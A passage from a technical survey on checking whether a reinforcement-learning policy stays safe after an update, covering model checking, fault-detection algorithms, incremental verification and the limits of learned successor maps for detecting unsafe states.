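In Lutz and colleagues' warehouse example, a robot had a guarantee of 0.88 for getting from one room to the next without hitting a wall. The guarantee fell to 0.70 when an obstacle appeared in a third room. The method required no retraining, and in some experiments it took about a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate. Lutz and colleagues keep the policy fixed, but their proof depends only on how the policy and environment behave together, so the same formula should cover a policy that has changed only in a known region. The formula would not help with Corridor and Ledge, because the changed state is Start, where C is at most 1, and the guarantee drops to zero.

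### Faults and states of unavoidable failure

When π' can reach an unsafe state, engineers will want to know which decision was the mistake. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, define two value functions that help to find it. They consider policies that choose one action in each state, and they count every possible outcome of an action, however unlikely. The value of a policy π is

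V^π(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise V^π(s) = the maximum of V^π(s') over all states s' that can follow π(s).

In the least solution, as before, V^π(s) is 1 if the policy can enter an unsafe state from s and 0 if it cannot. The best value, V*(s), is the minimum of V^π(s) over all policies. It is 1 in states of unavoidable failure, which Schmalz and Jain call unsafe. In the example, V*(Start) = 0 and V*(Ledge) = 1. Ledge is a state of unavoidable failure, even though 99% of trips across it end well, because no policy can rule out a fall.

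A fault is a choice that can take the agent from a state with V* = 0 to one with V* = 1. Choosing Ledge at Start is a fault, and slipping from Ledge into Pit is a consequence of it. Any path from a start where V* = 0 to an unsafe state contains a fault, because V* is 1 at the unsafe state and must change from 0 to 1 along the way. Conversely, a policy that commits a fault in a state it reaches can enter a state from which no policy can guarantee safety, so it has some path to an unsafe state. Therefore, if V* is 0 at the start, π' can reach an unsafe state exactly when it commits a fault in some state it reaches.

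V* does not depend on the agent's policy, so engineers can calculate it once and reuse it after every policy update, as long as the possible transitions and the list of unsafe states stay the same.

One way to calculate V* is to propagate unsafety backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and marks every action that can lead into the set. When every action in a state is marked, it adds that state to the set and repeats. In the example, it starts with Pit and adds Ledge, whose only action can lead to Pit. It then marks the choice of Ledge at Start, but it doesn't add Start because the choice of Corridor is unmarked. The earlier backward search under π' did add Start, because that search adds a state if the policy allows even one action that can lead into the set.

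Backward propagation takes time proportional to the number of transitions, which is probably the best achievable worst-case time. But it failed on Schmalz and Jain's test problems because the number of unsafe states was exponential in the size of the problem description, and the program ran out of memory while listing them. A compressed representation of these states also grew too large after a few steps.

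TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm by Jain and colleagues, works forwards from the state in question. It tries an action, examines each possible outcome in the same way, and moves on to another action if failure is unavoidable from any outcome. When a path loops back to a state still being examined, the algorithm provisionally accepts the loop. It can mark a group of mutually reachable states as safe only after it has finished examining the state where it entered the group.

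This delay can make the algorithm very slow. Schmalz and Jain constructed a problem with a first state, d layers of two states each, and a last state that leads back to the first. Every action can lead to either state in the next layer. There are no unsafe states, but TarjanSafe cannot confirm any state as safe until the end, so it follows all 2^d paths. With 30 layers, the problem has 62 states and more than a billion paths.

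Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, is a form of policy iteration. In each pass, it visits the states that a candidate policy can reach, each at most once. If an action leads to a known state of unavoidable failure, iPI tries the next action, and if every action does, it marks the current state as one of unavoidable failure too. It treats states already seen in the same pass as "maybe safe". This can be wrong when the policy contains loops, so iPI makes further passes until one encounters no states of unavoidable failure or the start has been marked. Each pass before the last marks at least one new state, so there can be no more passes than states.

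In the table, n is the number of states, m the number of state-action pairs, and b the largest number of outcomes an action can have. The best cases assume that a safe policy exists.

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation | Number of unsafe states | b · m |
| TarjanSafe | Number of states in the smallest safe policy | Exponential in m |
| iPI | Number of states in the smallest safe policy | b · m · n |

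Schmalz and Jain compared TarjanSafe and iPI on states that learned neural policies could reach, in planning and control problems with up to 80 integer variables. iPI decided almost every case within a second, but the two did not differ significantly over all the problems together. On a version of Flappy Bird that the researchers designed to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, iPI scaled exponentially better for states with a safe policy. It had no advantage for states where failure was unavoidable, because proving failure does not require following every path. iPI took longer when it started from the learned policy's preferences than when it tried actions in the order the model listed them. The short running times are partly due to the choice of problems, in which safe loops are often easy to find.

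These algorithms answer a harder question than whether π' is safe. For that alone, an ordinary search of its policy graph is enough.

### Recalculating after an update

The simplest way to use a model checker after an update is to build the chain for π' from scratch. COOL-MC does this and then passes the chain to Storm. Gross used the procedure on small policy networks whose weights a language model wrote directly. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever having fewer than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One network satisfied this requirement with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of the states. After the language model edited the weights to correct the wrong choices, the network chose a best action in 98.4% of the states, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell to 0. Model checking revealed the failure, and another edit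 brought the probability back to 1.

This happened in one of six runs, and the largest model in the study had only 16,496 states. Still, it clearly shows that an update can improve a policy by one measure while making it unsafe. Presumably most of the original errors were in states the taxi never reached, and the edit introduced a new error on the taxi's route.

Gross also took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them, with the same weights, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check ended at the second job, so it did not cover what the networks would do afterwards.

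The main obstacle to exact analysis is the size of the model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes a medical model small enough to analyze in full, both for all policies and for one trained policy, but notes that the full analysis becomes intractable in larger environments. Building only the states that one policy reaches allows larger models to be analyzed, though the resulting model can still be too large. Marzari and colleagues observe that there are no standard benchmarks for safety over many steps, so it is hard to say which tools scale best.

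Some of the earlier calculation may still be valid after an update. Kwiatkowska and colleagues divide the model into strongly connected components, groups of states that can all reach one another. They solve the components in order, starting with those that depend on no others. After a change, they recalculate only the components it affects. If the risk on Ledge rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the values for Ledge and Start need recalculating, but the value for Corridor does not. The benefit varied a great deal, even between two models of the same protocol, which lets computers agree on a value. The time fell from 10.5 seconds to 0.2 for one model and stayed at about 11 seconds for the other.

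Their method requires that no transition appear or disappear, so a transition's probability cannot change from zero to a positive number or back. This rules out the update from π to π' in the example, where the probability of going from Start to Ledge rises from 0 to 0.2. It also rules out most changes to a greedy policy. The method does allow updates between policies that give every action a positive probability, because their graphs are identical.

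Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues later allowed transitions to appear and disappear in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. Their method reuses the parts of the model that a change doesn't affect and starts the new calculation from the old solution. Building the model became up to about ten times faster, but solving it became at most about twice as fast, and in one case slightly slower. They studied changes to numbers written into the model's rules, so they could tell directly from the rules which states to rebuild. Engineers can't tell this from a change to a network's weights, so they still have to query the new policy in every state they want to carry over.

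### Making a finite model of a neural policy

All of these methods need a finite list of states, but a robot's position or speed can take any value in a range. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) gave an early method for making such a problem finite by grouping nearby states into regions. For each region, an optimization program finds lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network gives to each action across the states in that region. The method also calculates, for each action, a region containing every state the action could lead to. The result is an interval MDP, a model in which transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

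The highest probability of failure within k steps in this model is an upper bound on the true probability. If a region of starting positions replaces Start, and the network's probability of choosing Ledge varies between 0.1 and 0.3 within that region, the bound is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. When a range is too wide to be useful, the method splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

The shape of the regions can greatly affect the upper bound on the failure probability. In one task, the agent had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, and overlapping ones merged to save time, the bound was 0.63. With octagonal regions it was 0, and the computation took about the same half hour. The policy was therefore safe over that horizon, and the 0.63 was entirely an overestimate. For a car following another car over seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62,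 depending on the settings. For balancing a pole over six steps, the bound was 0.057 and took more than an hour to compute. These were typically the longest horizons that Bacci and Parker could verify within three hours. An update to the network's weights can change the action probabilities in every region, so each new check takes much of that time again.

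## Successor maps before and after a policy change

Running a model checker after every policy update can take hours. It would be more convenient to look up unsafe states in a successor map, a table that stores the policy's long-run consequences. Some agents already learn one because it helps them explore and adapt to new rewards, and its column for an unsafe state appears to show whether that state is reachable.

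### What the map contains

The entry M^π(s, y) is the expected discounted number of visits to state y when the agent starts in s and follows π. A visit after t steps counts as γ^t. The probability of being in y after t steps is the (s, y) entry of the matrix (P^π)^t, so

M^π = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + … = (I − γP^π)^(-1),

where I is the identity matrix. (Multiplying the series by I − γP^π cancels every term except I.)

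*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the map to reinforcement learning as a way of describing each state by the states that follow it. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) relates it to an older object, the fundamental matrix that Kemeny and Snell described in 1960, which is essentially the map without discounting.

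Here is the map for the Corridor and Ledge example with γ = 0.9. The update from π to π' changes only the row for Start.

| From | Start | Corridor | Ledge | Goal | Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, under π | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Start, under π' | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 8.0838 | 0.0162 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ledge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8.91 | 0.09 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

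In the column for Pit, the entry for Start is 0 under π and positive under π'. If each map is exact and belongs to the policy in use, this means that Pit is reachable from Start under π' but not under π. Every term in the series is zero or positive, so an entry is zero exactly when no path leads from the one state to the other. The column therefore shows whether Pit is reachable from each starting state, as a backward search does. Problems arise when someone treats the entry as a probability, learns the map from experience, or keeps using it after an update.

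### Learning the map from experience

An agent can learn the map without knowing the transition probabilities. Each row of the exact map equals a 1 for the present state plus γ times the average of the rows for the next states. Temporal-difference learning replaces that average with the one next state the agent actually saw. After a step from s to s', the rule that Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give is

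M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α · [1_s + γM(s', ·) − M(s, ·)],

where M(s, ·) is the whole row for s, α is the learning rate, and 1_s is a row with a 1 in position s and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the agent follows π', α is 0.1, and the row for Ledge is already correct. Each trip from Start to Ledge moves Start's entry for Pit a tenth of the way towards 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. Each trip to Corridor moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. One trip in five goes to Ledge, so the entry settles around 0.2 × 0.081 = 0.0162, the correct value.

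The rule changes only the row for the state the agent has just left, so information about a danger moves backwards one state at a time. If the table begins with zeros, the Pit entry in Start's row cannot rise until the Pit entry in Ledge's row has risen, which requires the agent to fall. Under π' the agent falls about once in 500 runs, so after 100 runs the Pit entry in Start's row is probably still zero. That zero is a false negative, even though the agent learned the map under the right policy.

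A single fall does not correct the estimate either. Many programs end the run when the agent enters Pit, so they count Pit once and the correct entry for Ledge is 0.009. With α = 0.1, the first fall raises that entry from 0 to 0.09, which is ten times too high. Each safe crossing then reduces it by a tenth. The entry drops to about two millionths after 100 safe crossings, which is the usual interval between falls. A lower learning rate makes the estimate steadier but slower to learn.

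Planning methods have a similar problem. Pham and Dam (2026), in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, study prioritized sweeping, which updates the states with the largest errors first. They prove that after the reward changes in one state, K updates leave every state more than K steps away with a priority of zero. Their alternative uses the inverse of I − γP, which spreads the effect of the change at once to every state that can reach it. Their proofs assume an exact model, and they say the guarantees do not extend to agents with learned models.

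### Why an entry is not a probability

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) shows the successor map for a small maze in which the agent moves at random. The entry for a neighboring square is 5.97. It can exceed 1, unlike a probability, because the agent returns to that square many times and each visit adds to the total.

In our example, the probability of ever entering Pit under π' is 0.002, but Start's entry for Pit is 0.0162, about eight times as high. Pit is absorbing, so every step after the fall also adds to the entry, and the discounted weights, measured from the fall, sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Counting only the first step in Pit gives 0.81 × 0.002 = 0.00162, which is lower than the probability because the fall comes two steps after the start and is discounted twice. Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later than we do here, which would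 make the entry 0.018. Anyone who sets an alarm threshold on these entries has to know which convention the program uses.

Discounting is most misleading when the danger is far away. With γ = 0.9, a disaster that is certain to happen in exactly 50 steps, counted once, has an entry of 0.9^50, or about 0.005. A disaster with a 0.57% chance of happening on the next step has the same entry, so no threshold can separate the two. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the certain disaster's entry to 0.61, but the same problem occurs at longer distances.

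The two quantities can differ widely when a task repeats. Suppose again that Goal sends the agent back to Start for another trip. The hitting probability under π' is then 1, but the map's entry is only 0.0595, even with Pit counted at every step.

Multiplying each row by 1 − γ turns it into a probability distribution. If the interaction ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, each rescaled entry is the probability that the agent is in that state when the interaction ends. Carvalho and colleagues describe it as the probability of reaching the state within a horizon that γ determines, which is correct only for states the agent never leaves. For Ledge under π', the rescaled entry is 0.018, but the probability of reaching Ledge before the interaction ends is 0.18, and the probability of ever reaching it is 0.2.

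### Counting only the first visit

Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the repeated counting. Their first-occupancy representation, F^π(s, u), is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the agent first enters u. If the agent never gets there, the contribution is 0. It satisfies

F^π(s, u) = 1 if s = u, and otherwise F^π(s, u) = γ · Σ_{s'} P^π(s, s') · F^π(s', u).

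An agent can learn F^π by temporal differences, much as it learns the successor map M^π. Every visit to u happens at or after the first one, so M^π(s, u) = F^π(s, u) · M^π(u, u). For Pit under π', this gives 0.00162 × 10 = 0.0162.

Moskovitz and colleagues developed the first-occupancy representation for rewards that an agent can collect only once. In one of their grid worlds, the first policy takes a long route to the goal and then keeps re-entering it, while the second goes there directly and never returns. The successor map gives the first policy a higher entry for the goal, while the first-occupancy representation gives the second policy a higher one. The first-occupancy representation is clearly more suitable for collisions, where the first occurrence is what matters.

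F is still not a hitting probability, because it discounts the first visit just as M does. The certain disaster 50 steps away therefore keeps its entry of 0.005. If we set γ to 1, the equations for F become those for the hitting probability from the exact methods. But Moskovitz and colleagues assume that γ is below 1, since their proof that repeated updates converge depends on it.

An exact entry F^π(s, u) bounds the probability of entering u within a stated horizon of H steps. A run that enters u within H steps contributes at least γ^H to F, so the probability is at most F^π(s, u)/γ^H. In the example with H = 2, the bound is 0.00162/0.81 = 0.002, which equals the true probability. With H = 50, the bound is 0.31, which is too loose to be very useful.

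If there are several unsafe states, adding up their first-occupancy columns counts some runs more than once. Suppose Ledge also counts as unsafe. The two entries for Start add up to 0.18162, but the correct figure for entering either state is 0.18, because every run that reaches Pit crosses Ledge first. The simplest solution is to merge all the unsafe states into one absorbing state before calculating anything.

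### The map belongs to the old policy

All these corrections assume that the map describes the policy in use, which it usually doesn't after an update. The map for π correctly has a 0 for Start to Pit. After the agent switches to π', that map still has a 0, but the true hitting probability is now 0.002. In the maze, Carvalho and colleagues give one square an entry of 0.16 under the random policy and 0.66 under the optimal policy, while squares off the best route drop to 0. They list this dependence on the policy among the map's main limitations.

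The most thorough tests of this limitation come from neuroscience. Russek and colleagues studied whether successor maps could explain how people and animals plan by simulating agents that had to adjust to changes in a maze without practicing the whole route again. In one test, a reward appeared in a new place, and in another, a barrier blocked the usual path. The third test, which they call policy revaluation, is the closest to a safety check after an update.

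In that test, the agent first learned to go from either of two starting places to a reward, R1, and so learned to turn away from one corner of the maze. The researchers then put a larger reward, R2, in that corner and placed the agent there to discover it. When they returned the agent to the first starting place, it still headed for R1. Its map had an entry of about zero for R2 because the old policy never went that way, and multiplying the reward by that entry gave a value of about zero. If R2 were a large harm instead of a large reward, the same calculation would miss it, producing a false negative.

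Russek and colleagues tried three ways of maintaining the map.

| Method | New reward | New barrier | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Recalculation from one-step transitions and past choices | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Replay of stored transitions, with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |

They report that the methods that fail do so under every choice of parameters. The agent in the second row recalculated its whole map before each decision, using an up-to-date model of the maze, but still failed because it combined the model with its past choices. A safety engineer can avoid this mistake, since the new policy is available and can be queried for its action in each state. But an engineer who has both π' and an accurate P can also calculate the hitting probability directly, without the map.

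The replay method succeeded because it updated the map as if the agent would next take the best action under the current rewards, rather than repeat its old choices. It made this update at each of 10,000 stored transitions drawn at random. With too little replay, it did no better than temporal-difference learning. It also needs the relevant transitions in memory, so an agent with no stored transition from Ledge to Pit would not learn that Ledge can lead to Pit, however much it replayed.

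One response is to keep a map for a random policy, which tries every action. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 520 people in which choices resembled those of an agent using such a map, although a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions could also explain them. A random-policy map has no blind spots of the kind above. If the agent flips a coin at Start, the entry for Pit is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.0405. A zero entry, if it is exact, means that no policy can reach the state. However, the entry for Pit is 0.0405 whether the agent follows π or π', so the map raises a false alarm about π and cannot detect the update.

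### The default representation

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, found a way to plan with a map that stays the same when the policy changes. They start from a default policy, usually one that chooses at random, and charge the agent a cost for departing from it. The cost is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their map, the default representation, is

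D = (diag(exp(−r/λ)) − T)^(-1),

where T holds the default policy's transition probabilities between the states where a run continues, and r holds the rewards in those states. The best achievable values v then follow from a linear equation,

exp(v/λ) = D · G · exp(g/λ),

where G holds the default probabilities of stepping from each of these states into each state where a run can end, and g holds the rewards for ending there. When the goals change, g changes and D does not. The new policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(v/λ) for the state it leads to.

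The method works well on the problems it was designed for. In a 10-by-10 maze, one stored map was enough to find the shortest path between any two squares, with a small adjustment for each new goal. The method also passed the policy revaluation test, and on randomly generated decision trees with seven levels it performed close to optimally on average.

D is closely related to a successor map. In most of the simulations, every step has a cost of 1, and the formula simplifies to D = c(I − cT)^(-1) with c = exp(−1/λ). This is the successor map of the default policy with a discount factor of c, multiplied by c, so D has the same discounting problem. D remains usable after the policy changes because it describes the default policy, which stays fixed. The second equation finds the new policy.

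Two of the method's assumptions matter a great deal for safety. The first is that the new policy never takes an action that the default policy rules out. If engineers used the safe policy π as the default, the method would assume that the agent never takes Ledge.

The second assumption is that the agent controls which state comes next. Piray and Daw extend the method to random outcomes by first solving the problem as if the agent could choose the outcome, then finding the actions that come closest to that solution. This fails in an example they give, where one option leads to a gamble between +10 and −10 and the other to a state with a better expected value. The method picks the gamble because its first step lets the agent choose the +10.

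A slip from Ledge is this kind of outcome. Suppose, as before, that Goal is worth 10 to an agent on Ledge and Pit is worth −50. The true expected value of being on Ledge is 9.4. With λ = 1 and no penalty for the step itself, the method gives ln(0.99e^10 + 0.01e^−50), or about 9.99. If Pit were worth −10,000, the true value would be −90.1 and the method would still give 9.99. Pit's value has almost no effect on the result, however low it is, because the calculation assumes that the agent can nearly always avoid falling.

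Even where its assumptions hold, the default representation gives the values of a policy that the method derives from the rewards, not a hitting probability. A safety check starts with a particular π', perhaps a neural network trained by other means, and neither D nor v depends on π'. Engineers who deploy the derived policy could calculate its hitting probability, but they would need the exact methods.

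### Correcting the old map

There is an exact formula for the difference between the old map and the new one. Write M and M' for the two maps and P and P' for the two transition matrices. Since M' is the inverse of I − γP' and M is the inverse of I − γP,

M' − M = M' · [(I − γP) − (I − γP')] · M = γ · M' · (P' − P) · M.

Multiplying out the middle expression shows the first equality, because M'(I − γP)M = M' and M'(I − γP')M = M.

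Each factor on the right has a plain meaning. M' gives the number of visits to the states where the policy has changed, P' − P is the change in where the agent goes next, and M gives what would follow from there under the old policy. In the example only Start has changed. The new policy sends 0.2 of the runs to Ledge instead of Corridor, the old map's entry for Ledge to Pit is 0.09, and the entry for Corridor to Pit is 0. The agent visits Start once, so

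M'(Start, Pit) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.0162,

which agrees with the table.

The formula has the unknown M' on both sides. When the policy has changed in only one state, x, we can solve for it. Let d be the change in row x of the transition matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result about inverse matrices, gives

M'(s, u) = M(s, u) + γ · M(s, x) · [Σ_y d(y)M(y, u)] / [1 − γ · Σ_y d(y)M(y, x)].

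This is a rank-one update. The denominator accounts for any change in how often the agent returns to x. In the basic example it is 1, because the agent never returns to Start. In the version where Goal leads back to Start, it is about 1.005, and the formula gives the entry of 0.0595 mentioned above.

*Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) also uses rank-one updates, for a sequence of policies that each differ from the last in exactly one state. For a map with 10,000 states, inverting the matrix from scratch takes on the order of 10^12 operations, while a rank-one update takes about 10^8. Piray and Daw add a barrier to their map using a more general correction, whose rank is the number of states the barrier affects. The saving shrinks as that number grows. If a neural network update changes the action in 1,000 of the 10,000 states, the correction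 takes roughly 10^11 operations.

Replacing M' on the right-hand side with M gives the approximation M + γM(P' − P)M. This equals 2M − M² + γMP'M, which Blier and colleagues call the Bellman–Newton operator and use to learn maps by joining known paths. The approximation is exact in the example, but it misses any danger that can be reached only through two or more changed decisions. Suppose that the old policy, if it ever reached Ledge, would step back to Corridor, and that the new policy continues across. Under the old policy, Start never leads to Ledge and Ledge never leads to Pit, so the approximation gives 0 for Start to Pit, although the correct entry is still 0.0162. Applying the operator a second time would find this route, because two applications cover paths with up to three changed decisions. The exact formula is generally safer.

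### The row the agent never learned

The correction in the example works only because the old map has the right number, 0.09, in the row for Ledge. That number was easy to obtain when we calculated the map from P, which covers every state whether or not the policy visits it. An agent that learns its map from experience is in a different position. It updates a row only when it leaves the corresponding state, and under π it never visits Ledge. If the table began with zeros, the row for Ledge still consists of zeros, and the correction becomes

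0 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.

The check reports that Pit is unreachable under π', which is a false negative. The algebra is exact and the check accounts correctly for the change at Start, so the error comes entirely from the missing row. Such errors are likely to be common, because an agent stops updating some rows once it avoids a danger, and the check needs those rows when a policy update sends the agent back there.

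Experience from early in training may not help much. Suppose the agent crossed Ledge 30 times before it settled on Corridor. There is a 74% chance that it never fell, in which case the row for Ledge has an entry for Goal but still a 0 for Pit. This misleading 0 is harder to notice than an empty row. A neural network used in place of the table would estimate Ledge's entry for Pit from similar states, and if most of those states are safe, the estimate will probably be close to zero too.

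The correction also requires P' − P, which depends on where the newly chosen action leads. If the agent has never taken the action for Ledge at Start, its data do not contain this information either.

A more cautious check counts visits to each state and treats a row with too few visits as unknown instead of as zero. It can then fill that row with the worst case, as Lutz and colleagues do for changed regions of an environment, which here means assuming that any visit to Ledge ends in Pit. The first-occupancy entry for Start becomes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This greatly overestimates the risk of falling, but it accurately estimates the discounted probability that π' takes the agent into a state about which the old data contain almost no information.

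## How accurate a learned successor map must be

A robot with a camera has too many possible states to list in a table, so researchers approximate the successor map with neural networks. A network returns a number for every pair of states, including pairs it has no data about. This leaves no empty rows that a cautious check could treat as unknown, so the check has to rely on estimates of uncertain quality. These estimates can support a safety claim only if their errors are small enough.

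### From tables to networks

One approach replaces the list of states with a shorter list of features. Let φ(s, a, s') be a vector of d numbers describing a transition, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a wall. The successor features of π are the expected discounted sum of these vectors when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s_0, a_0, s_1) + γφ(s_1, a_1, s_2) + γ²φ(s_2, a_2, s_3) + …].

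If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ · w, then its value under π is ψ^π · w. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use this kind of structure to handle new rewards without further training. For a safety check, the reward is 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and the features must be able to express it. If a single feature covers both Ledge and Pit, no choice of weights can distinguish standing on the ledge from having fallen off it.

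Successor measures, which Blier and colleagues developed, don't need features chosen in advance. In a continuous space the chance of visiting any exact state is usually zero, so the successor measure M^π(s, a, X) counts expected discounted visits to a set of states X. A network learns its density m^π relative to ρ, the distribution of states in the training data. The entry for the unsafe set U is then

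M^π(s, a, U) = the average of m^π(s, a, y) · 1[y ∈ U] over states y drawn from ρ,

where 1[y ∈ U] is 1 if y is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the data contain no unsafe state, this average is zero whatever the network has learned. Engineers can add artificial examples of unsafe states, but the network still won't have seen any transitions leading into them.

Forward-backward representations, or FB, split the density into two smaller networks:

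m^π(s, a, y) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(y).

F and B each return d numbers, and z is a vector that identifies the policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes F as a summary of the agent's expected future and B as a summary of the possible routes to a state. A map for 10,000 states has 100 million entries, while two factors with d = 100 need only 2 million numbers for one policy. But the approximate map has rank at most d, so all its rows are combinations of d basic patterns.

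### Which new policies the network covers

An ordinary successor feature network describes one policy. Universal successor features take a description of the policy as an extra input. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, write this input as an encoding z = e(π), but in practice z usually stands for a reward, and the network describes the best policy for that reward. Similarly, for a reward r, FB sets z to the average of B(s)r(s) over the data, and the agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

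If an update only changes the agent's z, and the agent still chooses actions by this rule, engineers can look up the new policy's entry without retraining. Errors are likely to be larger for rewards unlike those in training, where Di Ventura and colleagues note that the fit degrades.

Fine-tuning a separate policy network usually produces a π' that has no z. Suppose the trained family consists of one policy that always takes Corridor and one that always takes Ledge. With γ = 0.9, their entries for Start to Pit are 0 and 0.081. The correct entry for π', which takes Ledge a fifth of the time, is 0.0162, which neither policy's map gives. Generalized policy improvement, a common way to combine stored policies, may also produce a policy that matches none of the stored maps, because in each state it takes the action with the highest estimated value under any stored policy.

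For an arbitrary π', engineers can usually keep φ or B, which describe states rather than behavior, but they have to relearn ψ or F. The new learning target is φ(s, a, s') + γψ(s', a'), where π' chooses a' in state s'. Engineers can reuse old transitions if the environment hasn't changed and the transitions include the actions π' now takes. Di Ventura and colleagues also describe the proto successor measure, which writes every policy's density as Φ · y + b. Only the vector y depends on the policy, so in principle an update would require fitting only y, though the result could be no more accurate than the shared Φ and b allow.

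A change in the environment causes a separate error. Nikulski and colleagues trained a network to handle new combinations of rewards and transition probabilities. On grid tasks it reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. But when engineers apply new transition probabilities to predictions learned under the old ones, the result is exact only for the first transition. If the ledge crumbles, the first step from Start to Ledge stays the same, so the prediction from Start would still contain the old risk of falling.

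### How small the errors must be

Suppose engineers have relearned the map for π'. Let M' be the exact map, M̂ the learned one and P' the transition matrix under π'. For an unsafe state u, the one-step error in state s is

e(s) = 1[s = u] + γ · Σ_y P'(s, y) · M̂(y, u) − M̂(s, u).

An exact map has e(s) = 0 everywhere. The exact column for u satisfies (I − γP')M' = 1_u, where 1_u is 1 at u and 0 elsewhere, and the definition of e says that (I − γP')M̂ = 1_u − e. Subtracting the second equation from the first and multiplying by the inverse of I − γP', which is M' itself, gives

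M'(s, u) − M̂(s, u) = Σ_x M'(s, x) · e(x).

The error in an entry is the sum of the one-step errors, each weighted by how often π' visits the state where it occurs. Each row of M' adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so if every one-step error is at most ε in size, every entry in the column is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). Errors of opposite sign may cancel and make the actual error smaller than this bound, but a safety claim can't rely on that.

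With γ = 0.99, the possible error is 100ε. A disaster that has a 0.001 chance of happening at step 50, and ends the run, has an entry of 0.001 × 0.99^50, or about 0.0006. A map with ε above 0.000006 could therefore have a zero there and still be within its stated accuracy. To reliably distinguish this risk from a harmless entry that is slightly too high, ε has to be half that, or below about 0.000003.

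If the unsafe state is absorbing and the program counts every step spent in it, the entry is 100 times larger. But the unsafe state's own entry also rises from 1 to 100, so the network must be just as precise relative to its largest output.

### Turning an entry into a bound on risk

The bound from first-occupancy entries also works for successor entries, which are never smaller. The probability of hitting an unsafe state within H steps is at most M'(s, u)/γ^H. For a learned map, the margin for error has to go in before the division:

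h_H ≤ [M̂(s, u) + ε/(1 − γ)] / γ^H.

When there are several unsafe states, merging them into one first is again simplest. The table shows the resulting bound for H = 50 when ε is 0.00001 and the learned entry is exactly zero.

| γ | Margin, ε/(1 − γ) | Conversion factor, 1/γ^50 | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 194 | 0.0194 |
| 0.98 | 0.0005 | 2.75 | 0.0014 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.65 | 0.0017 |
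| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.0105 |

Adding the margin after the conversion would give 0.0001 for γ = 0.9, which is 194 times too low. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the conversion factor but increases the margin. The best choice for a zero entry is γ = H/(H + 1), or about 0.98 here, and even then the bound is 137 times ε. To show that a risk is below 0.001 over 50 steps, engineers would need ε below about 0.000007 in every state. They could support a similar claim without a map by completing a few thousand trial runs with no accidents.

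Learning the hitting probability without discounting would avoid the conversion, but it can make the network classify every state as unsafe. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) reports this result, at a threshold of 1%, for a network trained only on failures. The test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a run failed if the robot fell within 500 steps. The result is expected, since a probability of 1 in every state solves the hitting equations. Adding a target set, such as Goal, where the failure probability is fixed at zero, solves the problem. If every run ends within 50 steps, the same derivation then gives a margin of at most 50ε with no conversion. A bound of 0.001 therefore needs ε below 0.00002, which is still demanding but about three times easier to meet than the requirement with discounting.

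### What an average training loss leaves out

The bounds require a limit on the error in every state, but training minimizes an average over the data. Suppose a dataset has a million transitions, and 100 of them start in a state with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on the next step. The network wrongly gives that state an entry of zero and is exact everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, the one-step error there is 0.099, but the average over the dataset is about 0.00001. Using this average as ε would give the table's bound of 0.0017, even though the true risk is 0.1 if π' enters the state on every run.

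The average can even be zero. A map trained only on runs of π has no data from Ledge, so a false zero in Ledge's row adds nothing to the training loss, even though it makes the map miss all of the risk under π'.

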